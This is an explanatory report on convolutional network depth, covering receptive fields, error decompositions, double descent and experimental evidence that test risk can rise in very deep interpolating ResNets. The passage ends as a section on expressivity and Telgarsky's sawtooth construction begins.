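# Why depth helps convolutional networks: the expressivity, sparsity and student-teacher explanations, and whether they predict harm at large depth

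## What are depth, locality and test risk in a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a neural network that processes images and other data on a grid through a sequence of layers. In most layers, each unit computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of example images. The depth of the network is the number of layers with trainable weights between its input and its output. Adding depth usually lowers the error on new images, but past some point the error can rise again even when the network fits its training images perfectly. This report examines whether theorists' explanations of why depth helps also account for this harm.

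### Inside a convolutional layer

A layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers, and each grid is a channel. A colour photograph has three channels: red, green and blue. The layer's weights come in filters. A filter is a small block of weights, most often 3 pixels by 3, with a separate 3×3 slice for every input channel. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the sum with the same weights until it has covered the image. The result is one new grid, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 output channels. The number of channels is the layer's width. For filter $o$, the value at position $(i,j)$ is

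$$H_{o,i,j} = u_o + \sum_{c}\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} K_{o,c,a,b}\,X_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b}$$

where $X$ is the input, $K$ holds the weights, $c$ runs over the input channels and $u_o$ is the constant. Most networks then apply a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. Without some such function, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map.

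*Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes, gives an example of a filter that detects vertical edges. Its left column is all 1s, its middle column 0s and its right column −1s. Over flat colour, the products sum to zero. Over a boundary between a bright left side and a dark right side, they add up to a large number, so the output channel maps where these edges are. In practice, people don't write such filters by hand because the network learns them during training.

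In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input value. A convolutional layer adds two restrictions. Locality, or sparse connectivity, means that each unit depends only on a small patch of the input. Weight sharing means that every position uses the same filter. The chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates both with eight input numbers and eight units. A fully connected layer needs 64 weights. If shifting the input by one place must only shift the output by one place, the weights must be equal along each diagonal of the 8×8 weight table, which leaves 15. If each unit also depends only on its own position and the two neighbouring ones, 3 weights remain.

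The savings on a real image are much larger. A first layer with 64 channels and 3×3 filters on a 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 output units, each of which depends on 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 input values.

- The convolutional layer has 64 filters of 27 weights, or 1,728 (plus 64 constants).
- A locally connected layer, which keeps the patches but gives every unit its own 27 weights, has 1,769,472, or about 1.8 million.
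- A fully connected layer has 3,072 weights for each unit, or about 201 million.

Locality thus cuts the count by a factor of about 114, and weight sharing cuts it by a further 1,024, the number of positions in the image. Sharing is an assumption about images, and it can be wrong. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give the case of centred photographs of faces, where eyes and hair always appear in the same places and separate filters for separate regions may work better. (Those notes also use the word "depth" for the number of channels, a common source of confusion.)

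A 3×3 filter centered on a border pixel extends past the image. The usual remedy is zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros and keeps a 32×32 grid at 32×32. But the zeros affect the outputs near the border. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation*, a filter of nine 1s applied to a uniform image of 1s outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. Circular padding makes all positions alike by continuing the left edge from the right edge and the top from the bottom. This suits theorists, but practitioners rarely use it.

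A pooling layer has no weights. It replaces each small window of a channel, typically 2×2, with its maximum or average value, which shrinks the grid. The end of the network turns the last grids into a single answer. Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions before the final fully connected layer, whereas flattening gives every position its own weight in that layer.

Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add the input $x$ of a block of layers to the layers' output $F(x)$, giving $x + F(x)$. These networks are called ResNets. The ResNets that Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler trained in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2021) have two convolutional layers in each block, plus one layer before the blocks and one after. A ResNet with eight blocks therefore has depth 2 + 2 × 8 = 18.

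### How far a unit reaches

A unit in the first layer depends on a 3×3 patch of pixels. A unit in the second layer depends on a 3×3 patch of first-layer units, and their overlapping patches together cover 5×5 pixels. Every further layer adds one pixel on each side, so after $D$ layers the unit depends on a patch of $(2D+1)\times(2D+1)$ pixels, its receptive field. For filters of size $k_l$ that move $s_l$ pixels at a time (the stride), *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) has the general formula for the width of the patch:

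$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{D} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

When residual connections create several paths through a network, the path with the largest receptive field determines the size of the network's receptive field. With 3×3 filters at stride 1, the field grows by only 2 pixels per layer, so covering a photograph 224 pixels wide would take more than 100 layers. Strides and pooling speed up this growth. A stride of 2 doubles the number of pixels that each later layer adds, so three layers with strides of 2, 2 and 1 cover 15 pixels, compared with 7 at stride 1.

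The pixels in a unit's receptive field do not affect it equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced the paths by which a pixel can affect a unit. In one dimension, with two layers of filter size 3, the five pixels in the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the top unit. As layers are added, this profile approaches a bell curve whose standard deviation grows only with the square root of depth. For $D$ layers of size-3 filters with equal weights, it is $\sqrt{2D/3}$ pixels. At 16 layers the receptive field is 33 pixels wide, wider than a 32-pixel image, while the standard deviation is about 3.3 pixels.

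The derivation applies to linear networks with equal or random weights. In measurements on artificial networks, the fitted exponent was 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Luo and colleagues also found that residual connections narrow the effective region and that training widens it. So extra depth does not necessarily stop being useful at the layer where the receptive field covers the image.

### Test risk and its parts

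A loss function scores a single prediction, for instance by the squared difference between the output and the label. The training risk of a network $f$ is its average loss on the $n$ training examples, and its test risk is its expected loss on a new example from the same source:

$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Experimenters can't compute the expectation exactly, so they estimate it on held-out examples, the standard procedure in Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*. A network interpolates when its training risk is zero or very close to zero.

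How far does a trained network fall short of the best possible predictor $f^*$, and why? Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split the shortfall into three terms, and the review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, still organises the whole field around them. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions that an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. Let $f_{\mathcal F}$ be the member of that set with the lowest test risk, $f_n$ the member with the lowest training risk, and $\tilde f$ the network that training actually delivers. Then

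$$R(\tilde f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error is the error that remains when no setting of the weights gives the best predictor, and neither more data nor longer training reduces it. Estimation error arises because the member of $\mathcal F$ that best fits a finite sample may not have the lowest test risk. Optimisation error arises when training does not find $f_n$.

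Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, points out that the functions a convolutional network can compute are a subset of those its locally connected version can compute, which are in turn a subset of those the fully connected version can compute. The fully connected network therefore has the lowest approximation error of the three, but it needs far more images to do well because its estimation error is higher. The Princeton notes give a provable example of this gap. The inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label records whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A simple convolutional network can reach 95% accuracy with a number of examples that does not grow with $d$, while a fully connected network under ordinary gradient training needs on the order of $d^2$. With such training, rotating all the inputs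 rotates the learned function with them, so the data must rule out an enormous number of rotated versions of the target, and each label supplies at most one bit.

Interpolation complicates the split. Bottou and Bousquet assume that $f_n$ is unique, but a large network can usually fit the training data exactly in many ways that differ in test risk. The training algorithm determines which one is found. It is natural to count any resulting increase in test risk as estimation error, since more data would reduce it. Jiao and colleagues measure optimisation error as a gap in training risk, so by their definition an interpolating network has practically none.

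A residual block with zero weights passes its input through unchanged, so a deeper ResNet can compute everything that a shallower one of the same width can, and its approximation error cannot be higher. If the deeper network also interpolates the training data, any rise in test risk must come from estimation error, defined broadly to include the effect of which of the many perfect fits training finds.

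Bias and variance divide the error differently. Imagine drawing many training sets $S$ from the same source, training a network $f_S$ on each, and averaging the results into $\bar f$. For squared loss, the expected error at an input $x$, apart from noise in the labels, is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(f_S(x)-f^*(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar f(x)-f^*(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(f_S(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

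Bias can be positive even when approximation error is zero. Take linear regression with $n$ examples in $d > n$ dimensions, with a linear target and inputs distributed equally in all directions. The model can represent the target exactly, so approximation error is zero. But gradient descent from zero leaves the weights at zero in directions that the examples do not span. Averaged over training sets, the learned predictor is the target multiplied by $n/d$, and the difference between the two is bias.

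### Double descent and the neural tangent kernel

When width grows at fixed depth, test risk typically falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly), and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and it differs from the textbook expectation that bias falls and variance rises with model size, giving a single U-shaped curve. In regression on $N$ random features, the peak is at $N = n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, according to the lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023). For networks with $K$ outputs and squared loss, it is at roughly $Kn$ parameters, according to *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022), and suitable regularisation can hide it. The peak is mostly due to variance. Near the threshold, the model has barely enough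 freedom to fit every noisy label, so small changes in the data change the fit greatly. Far beyond the threshold, many exact fits exist, and in the linear case gradient descent from near zero picks the one with the smallest weights. Double descent does not imply that larger models always generalise better, as the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. Proofs exist for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but as of late 2026 there was no complete theory for deep networks, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). Nichani and colleagues observed the second descent in interpolating ResNets as width grew at fixed depth, and this observation does not show how test risk changes as depth grows.

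For extremely wide networks, theorists can write down the function that training produces. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, and for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ define the kernel $K(x,x') = \langle \partial f(x)/\partial\theta,\ \partial f(x')/\partial\theta\rangle$. It measures how much a training step that moves the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$, and so acts as a measure of similarity. In an ordinary network $K$ changes as training proceeds. As the width goes to infinity, under the right scaling, it settles to a fixed function that does not depend on the random initial weights. This limit is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If gradient descent on squared loss runs to the end, the network's prediction, averaged over initialisations, is

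$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $y$ their labels. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, build their analysis of very deep networks on this formula. Each prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels, and at a training input it returns that input's own label, so the predictor interpolates. Depth enters only through $K$. The convolutional version is the CNTK, for which Arora and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found the first efficient exact algorithm. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, was 6 percentage points below that of the matching finite network. One should therefore be careful about carrying conclusions from the kernel to real networks, because a fixed kernel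 means fixed features, whereas a finite network can change its features as it learns.

Nichani and colleagues list four frameworks that others have used to study the role of depth in convolutional networks: expressivity (which functions deep networks can represent), sparsity (the sparse connections of convolution and the sparse structure of the functions to be learned), student-teacher training (one network learning from another) and implicit regularization (the tendency of training to favour some exact fits to the training data over others). They write that none of this work gives an explicit connection to generalization. For the first three, the question is which of the three errors each one addresses, and whether it would have predicted that test risk rises again at large depth.

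## Does test risk really rise when a convolutional network gets too deep?

Before asking which theory explains the rise in test risk, we need to establish whether and when it happens. Deeper networks can do worse on new images for two unrelated reasons. Sometimes training goes badly, and the deeper network makes more mistakes even on its training images. This is optimisation error, and better training methods can fix it. In other cases the deeper network interpolates, meaning it fits its training images almost perfectly, but still misclassifies more new images than a shallower network does. This rise is harder to explain, because there is almost no training error left to remove.

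### Bad training and overfitting in the first ResNets

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the paper that introduced ResNets, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) first tested "plain" networks, which are ordinary stacks of convolutional layers without residual connections. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer plain network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images and an 18-layer one 27.94%. The deeper network also had higher error on the training images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, training and test error rose with depth in plain networks of 20 to 56 layers, and a 110-layer one had an error above 60%.

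Overfitting cannot explain the 34-layer network's higher training error, because overfitting would lower it. Lack of capacity cannot explain it either, since the 34-layer network could copy the 18-layer network's weights and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training didn't reach that solution or anything as good. He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance over a small batch of images, and the gradients had healthy sizes. Tripling the number of training steps did not help.

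Residual connections mostly stopped error from rising with depth. In "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", the 34-layer ResNet had an ImageNet error of 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer one, and its training error was lower too. Error kept falling up to 152 layers, the deepest ResNet the paper tested on ImageNet.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports CIFAR-10 results for residual networks of different depths. Each network has three stages of $n$ residual blocks, with two layers per block, for a total depth of $6n+2$. Each new stage halves the grid's width and height and doubles the channels. Test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 7.51% at 32, 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110. It rose to 7.93% at 1,202 layers ($n = 200$), although training error was below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer network.

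He and colleagues attributed that result to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights for 50,000 training images, compared with 1.7 million weights at 110 layers, and they had used none of the strong regularisers common on this dataset. Bad training does not explain the result, and chance probably doesn't either. Five runs of the 110-layer network averaged 6.61% test error with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, so the gap is about eight standard deviations. However, they report only one figure for 1,202 layers and none for depths between 110 and 1,202, so the experiment does not show where test error starts to rise or what shape the curve takes.

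### The sweep of Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler

To trace that curve among networks that interpolate, Nichani and colleagues trained ResNets of 18 depths, from 10 to 100 layers, at widths of 8, 16, 32 and 64. Width is the number of channels in the first of four stages, and that number doubles at each later stage. They trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images (25,000), varied with random crops and horizontal flips. They used squared loss and ran stochastic gradient descent for 500 epochs (passes through the data), with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 200 epochs. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

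At widths 16, 32 and 64, test loss first fell with depth and then rose. Training loss came close to zero, so the rise cannot come from a failure to fit the data. At width 8, test loss fell and then levelled off, and training loss did not reach zero even at large depths. Nichani and colleagues conclude that test loss starts to rise only once a network can interpolate, meaning fit its training data exactly. This would also explain why practitioners often see depth help without limit. The width 8 result is consistent with their conclusion, but it is only one width, and those networks also had far fewer weights, which might explain the difference instead.

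Test loss still rose with depth when the training data was cut to 500 images per class, in networks of width 32 trained for 2,000 epochs.

Many parts of a ResNet might be responsible, so they also built a much simpler network. It is a stack of 3×3 convolutional layers at stride 1, each followed by batch normalisation and a variant of the ReLU, with an average over positions at the end. It has no residual connections, downsampling between layers or fully connected layers. They trained these stacks at width 16 to classify images from two, five or ten classes of CIFAR-10, shrunk to 16×16 pixels. They did the same for classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet at 32×32 pixels. They used five seeds and trained for 2,000 epochs or until the network classified every training image correctly.

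Past a critical depth, test accuracy dropped sharply. With two or five classes, it kept dropping after training accuracy had reached 100%. With ten classes, the width-16 networks had barely reached the interpolation threshold, so Nichani and colleagues repeated the test at width 32 and found the same decline well past the threshold. As depth grew, test accuracy approached that of a fully connected network with 4,096 units per layer, and sometimes fell below it. Convolutional networks usually do much better than fully connected ones on images, but enough depth seems to erode that advantage.

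One should be a little careful with this result because the stacks are plain networks in He and colleagues' sense, which train badly at large depth. They did eventually fit their data, but a network that is hard to train to a perfect fit may end up with one that generalizes poorly.

This worry doesn't apply to the CNTK, because its predictor comes from a formula and interpolates at every depth. The CNTK also has no random initial weights, batch normalisation or stages. Nichani and colleagues computed it for 250 plane images and 250 truck images from CIFAR-10, with 3×3 filters, a final flattening layer, and either zero or circular padding. Test loss fell up to a critical depth and then rose, and accuracy fell beyond that depth. They found the same pattern with 100 images per class for two, five and ten classes, and with a final pooling layer instead of flattening.

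The training sets are tiny because the computation is slow. At depth 500, with 500 training and 500 test images, it took about two days on one graphics processor. Still, the result shows that, at least when data are scarce, test risk can rise with depth without finite width, unlucky initial weights or optimisation problems.

### Bias and variance at different depths

The most direct measurements of whether bias or variance rises come from Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random into two halves and trained the same architecture on each. Half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs on a test image is an unbiased estimate of the variance. They averaged this estimate over three random splits and subtracted it from the total squared error to get the squared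 bias, which includes any noise in the labels.

One study compared ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers, all using the same kind of block so that block design did not vary with depth. As depth grew, bias fell and variance rose, but the differences in variance were only about 0.01, small compared with the changes in bias, so total risk usually fell. The pattern was the same with a three-layer block design and on test images with artificial noise and blur.

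Width affects variance differently. When Yang and colleagues widened a network, its variance rose and then fell, while its bias only fell. This helps explain why adding width is safe in the long run. They saw no such fall in variance across the three depths they tested, and they warned that very deep networks might have low bias but variance so high that adding layers does harm.

That warning suggests a possible mechanism for the U-shape, in which bias levels off while variance keeps growing. But it extrapolates from three depths, all shallower than the 100-layer networks of Nichani and colleagues, who used a similar training recipe but did not split the error of their finite networks into bias and variance. In Nichani and colleagues' theory of linear kernels, depth changes the bias as well. Yang and colleagues' own data also fit the mechanism imperfectly, because at large widths their 50-layer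 network had a slightly higher bias than the two shallower ones. They attributed this to difficulties in training it, but bias may itself begin to rise at some depth, and their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Depth, placement and the number of weights

In the ResNet sweep, Nichani and colleagues added blocks to all four stages up to 34 layers, but only to stage 3 beyond that. The 34-layer network has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages, while the 100-layer network has 3, 4, 39 and 3. The right-hand part of the curve therefore shows the effect of lengthening a single stage, and a network that grew evenly across stages might behave differently.

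Where the extra blocks are added matters for two reasons. The grid in stage 3 is a quarter as wide as the image, so each 3×3 layer there extends the receptive field by 8 pixels, compared with 2 in stage 1. A stage 3 block also has four times as many channels, and hence sixteen times as many weights, or $2 \times 9 \times (4w)^2 = 288w^2$ at width $w$, compared with $18w^2$ in stage 1. At width 64, going from 34 to 100 layers by adding blocks in stage 3 adds about 39 million weights to a network that had about 21 million.

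Nichani and colleagues did test placement by lengthening either stage 1 or stage 3 at width 32. The networks with a longer stage 3 had higher test loss. The researchers' explanation is that a block after downsampling adds more to the network's effective depth. But we would expect the same result from the sixteenfold difference in weights, so we can't tell from this comparison which is responsible.

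The confound makes the exact shape of the ResNet curves hard to interpret, but it doesn't make the rise itself doubtful, because He and colleagues' 1,202-layer network has stages of equal depth, and the simple stacks and the CNTK have no stages.

In a related experiment on ResNets of 10 and 18 layers at width 32, test loss rose as the filters were enlarged with depth held fixed. A large filter can reproduce any smaller one by setting its outer weights to zero, so enlarging the filters only adds to the functions the network can represent. Nichani and colleagues take this as support for an explanation in terms of expressivity, in which the network is rich enough to fit the data in ways that generalise badly. If so, the harm isn't peculiar to depth. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, since a wider network can also represent more functions, and widening an interpolating ResNet lowered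 test loss. The kind of capacity must matter, and the relevant difference may be that larger filters and more layers both let a unit draw on a larger region of the image, while extra channels do not.

Each of the main ResNet curves is based on only three seeds, and the experiments on placement, filter size and the smaller training set used only one. All the ResNets used essentially the same training recipe.

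Studies also measure performance differently. Nichani and colleagues' main evidence for ResNets is squared loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network's output for the correct class drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and all other outputs remain lower. The prediction is still right, but the squared error on that output grows from 0.01 to 0.16. So a U-shape in loss might partly reflect less confident predictions, with only a few extra mistakes. The other experiments give some evidence that too much depth also causes more mistakes. He and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers, and the simple stacks and the CNTK had lower accuracy as well as higher loss.

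### Training recipes that remove the rise

In 2016 two groups trained ResNets of more than 1,000 layers that did better than shallower ones. Their changes were modest.

In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) rearranged the residual block. In the original design, a ReLU acts on the sum $x + F(x)$, so every block can cut off negative values in the signal. The new design, called pre-activation, applies batch normalisation and the ReLU before the weights, inside $F$, and leaves the sum alone. The signal can then pass unaltered from any block to any later one.

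Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, left the block as it was and changed the training. For each small batch of images they switched off a random set of blocks, so that only the shortcut remained:

$$H_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b_\ell\,f_\ell(H_{\ell-1}) + H_{\ell-1}\big), \qquad \Pr(b_\ell = 1) = 1 - \frac{\ell}{2L}$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the output of block $\ell$, $f_\ell$ is the layers inside it, $L$ is the number of blocks, and $b_\ell$ is 1 when the block is on and 0 when it is off. Early blocks almost always stay on during training, and the last block stays on half the time. In a 110-layer network, about 40 of the 54 blocks are on at a time, on average. At test time all the blocks are on, and each block's contribution is multiplied by the probability that it was on in training. Huang and colleagues argue that this should help because gradients reach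 the early layers more strongly through a shorter network, and because the final network acts like an average over many networks of different depths.

The table gives the percentage of test images (validation images for ImageNet) that each network misclassified.

| Source | Data | Recipe | Shallower network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2015 | CIFAR-10 | original | 110 layers: 6.43 | 1,202 layers: 7.93 |
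| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | original block, longer training | 110 layers: 6.41 | 1,202 layers: 6.67 |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | stochastic depth | 110 layers: 5.25 | 1,202 layers: 4.91 |
| He and colleagues, 2016 | CIFAR-10 | original | 164 layers: 5.93 | 1,001 layers: 7.61 |
| He and colleagues, 2016 | CIFAR-10 | pre-activation | 164 layers: 5.46 | 1,001 layers: 4.92 |
| He and colleagues, 2016 | CIFAR-100 | original | 164 layers: 25.16 | 1,001 layers: 27.82 |
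| He and colleagues, 2016 | CIFAR-100 | pre-activation | 164 layers: 24.33 | 1,001 layers: 22.71 |
| He and colleagues, 2016 | ImageNet | original | 152 layers: 21.3 | 200 layers: 21.8 |
| He and colleagues, 2016 | ImageNet | pre-activation | 152 layers: 21.1 | 200 layers: 20.7 |

With the original recipe, error rises with depth in every pair. With pre-activation or stochastic depth, it falls in every pair. (CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.)

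The size of the rise also varies a lot without either change. Huang and colleagues repeated the 2015 comparison on the same 1,202-layer architecture, but they trained for 300 epochs, roughly twice as long as He and colleagues, and kept the network from the epoch with the lowest error on 5,000 held-out images. The rise shrank from about 1.3 points to about a quarter of a point, which is not much larger than the variation between runs.

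Some of the original recipe's failures are training failures. The 1,001-layer network with the original block reduced its training error very slowly at first. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) reports that the original ResNet's training loss gets worse between 164 and 1,001 layers, and that training doesn't converge at 2,000 layers or more. The paper's modified ResNet reduced its training loss steadily up to 3,002 layers. So the original 1,001-layer result is weak evidence about interpolating networks. The ImageNet comparison is better evidence, because the original 200-layer ResNet had a lower training error than the 152-layer one but a higher validation error. This is ordinary overfitting, on a dataset 25 times the size of CIFAR-10.

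These recipes seem to remove the rise partly through regularisation. Pre-activation networks of 110 and 164 layers ended with slightly higher training loss than networks with the original block, but lower test error. He and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation regularises more strongly in the pre-activation block, because in the original block the shortcut immediately adds an unnormalised signal to the normalised output. Stochastic depth injects noise much as dropout does, but it doesn't always lower error. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues' 152-layer network had an error of 21.98% with stochastic depth and 21.78% without it, after equal numbers of epochs.

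In reply to cases where depth keeps helping, Nichani and colleagues point to EfficientNet, a family of image networks from 2019 that grows in depth, width and image resolution together. Its test performance improves with size, but its training loss does not get near zero, so it is not evidence about interpolating networks. This is a fair answer for EfficientNet, but it works less well for the 1,001-layer pre-activation network, which had the lowest training loss of any model that He and colleagues tried in 2016 and still did better on new images than the 164-layer one. Only one of the three layers in each of its blocks uses 3×3 filters, so it is a less extreme case than its layer count implies, but it is still a serious counterexample to any claim that excess depth must harm a network that fits its data very closely. The defensible claim is only that depth can harm such networks under light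 regularisation, and that the right block design or the right noise can prevent this at depths of up to about 1,000 layers.

### Depth sweeps in 2025 and 2026

*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the sweep of Nichani and colleagues, and it partly supports the rise in test risk. The experiments varied depth and width together, with five seeds per setting. The networks have depth $6n+2$, with added depth spread equally across three stages rather than concentrated in one. On CIFAR-10, test loss fell with depth and then clearly rose again. On CIFAR-100 it did not rise within the range tested, though Cheng, Liu and colleagues suggest that their deepest network may not have been deep enough. The best depth also depended on width, and wide networks were much less prone to the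 rise than narrow ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Nichani and colleagues, whose narrowest networks were the only ones in their sweep without a clear rise in test risk. The two studies use different layouts, so equal width doesn't imply equal capacity, and settling the question would require comparing training losses.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a partial theory. Take a trained network, insert a new residual block that starts out as the identity, and train on $M$ examples. Under assumptions about the architecture and the selection of the final network, they prove that with high probability

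$$R(f_{\text{old}}) - R(f_{\text{new}}) \ge G + T - 2\epsilon$$

Here $G$ is the drop in test risk available from a small step in the new block's weights, $T$ is the further drop in training loss that training achieves, and $\epsilon$, which shrinks as $M$ grows, bounds the gap between training and test risk. Adding the block is guaranteed to lower test risk when $G + T$ exceeds $2\epsilon$. In the experiments, the average gradient of the loss just before the final layer, on which $G$ depends, weakened as networks got deeper. When the gains are too small, the inequality no longer guarantees improvement, but it does not imply that test risk rises.

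Another recent paper, *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026), finds that test accuracy levels off with depth on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The gap between test and training loss did not grow with the number of layers either. The paper treats a ResNet as solving a differential equation in small steps over a fixed time, so more layers mean finer steps. This design makes the result plausible. If each block changes the signal less as more blocks are added, a very deep network is nearly the same function as a moderately deep one, and extra layers should do little harm.

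Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, compared eight networks from three families on CIFAR-10. Plain stacks of up to 19 layers soon stopped improving as layers were added, while ResNets continued to improve up to 50 layers. They attribute the difference to shortcuts, which shorten the average path through the network. A two-layer residual block, for example, has one path of length 2 and one of length 0, for an average of 1. These networks are too shallow to test whether risk rises at large depth, since a ResNet still improved at 110 layers even with the original 2015 recipe.

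*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found the same split between datasets as Cheng and colleagues, but in transformers, which use attention instead of convolution. It trained them at depths of up to 32 layers, with a mild form of stochastic depth in all the deeper models. Training accuracy rose with every increase in depth on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose as well on CIFAR-100, but levelled off after 12 layers on CIFAR-10.

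As of late 2026, test risk does appear to rise in very deep convolutional networks, but only under some conditions. The rise appears most reliably on CIFAR-10 with light regularisation. Several studies with other designs find a plateau instead, and on harder tasks the rise comes at greater depth or beyond any depth tried so far. A more decisive test would bring every network to near-zero training loss, deepen all stages evenly, and repeat the depth sweep with and without stochastic depth.

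*Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow* (2025) distinguishes a rise from a plateau in theory by balancing an approximation error that falls with depth against a bound on the estimation error. If the bound keeps growing with depth, some intermediate depth is best, and that depth increases with the number of training examples. If the bound levels off, all depths beyond some threshold are equally good. The best depth also depends on the target. It grows logarithmically with the sample size when approximation error falls exponentially with depth, and as a power of the sample size when approximation error falls more slowly, as a power of depth. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, so sample size cannot explain why the rise shows up on one and not the other, but a difference in how many layers their targets take to approximate could.

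## What can deep networks compute that shallow ones cannot?

According to the expressivity account, depth helps because a deep network of moderate size can represent functions that a shallow network can represent only at enormous size. A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between the input and output layers, has depth 2. Theorems from the late 1980s show that such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes if its hidden layer is wide enough. This is the universal approximation property, and it is why the comparison has to take size into account. But Eldan and Shamir (2015) point out in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that the width may have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a network of that size is useless in practice.

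A ReLU network computes a continuous function that splits the input space into finitely many regions and is linear plus a constant within each. For every function of this kind, there is a ReLU network that computes it exactly. One hidden layer can approximate the maximum of three numbers but can't compute it exactly. Until recently, the best general constructions used a number of hidden layers that grew with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers always suffice. Adding more layers therefore doesn't let networks compute any new functions, but it can reduce the size of the network needed.

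The maximum of $n$ numbers shows how many units depth can save. It is the hardest case for exact computation, because every piecewise linear function is a sum of such maxima, each taken over linear functions of the inputs. A deep network can compare the numbers in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one is left. Since $\max(s,t) = t + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$, and passing $t$ along takes two more ReLU units, each comparison takes three units. Ten numbers take four rounds and 31 units, including those that carry unpaired numbers to the next round. The two-layer formula that Brunck and colleagues construct has one term for every choice of a number, every ordering of the others and every subset of all but one of the positions in that ordering. This gives $n!\,2^{n-2}$ terms, or about 929 million for ten numbers, before counting the smaller maxima that the formula leaves over.

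This is the size of one construction, and smaller ones may exist. For six numbers the formula has 11,520 terms, but *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units. The tournament needs 17 units in total. Showing that a shallow network *must* be large requires a lower bound on its size, which is harder to prove.

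### Telgarsky's sawtooth

The simplest such lower bound is due to Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It starts from the tent map, a function of one number that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

$$m(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big), \qquad 0\le x\le 1$$

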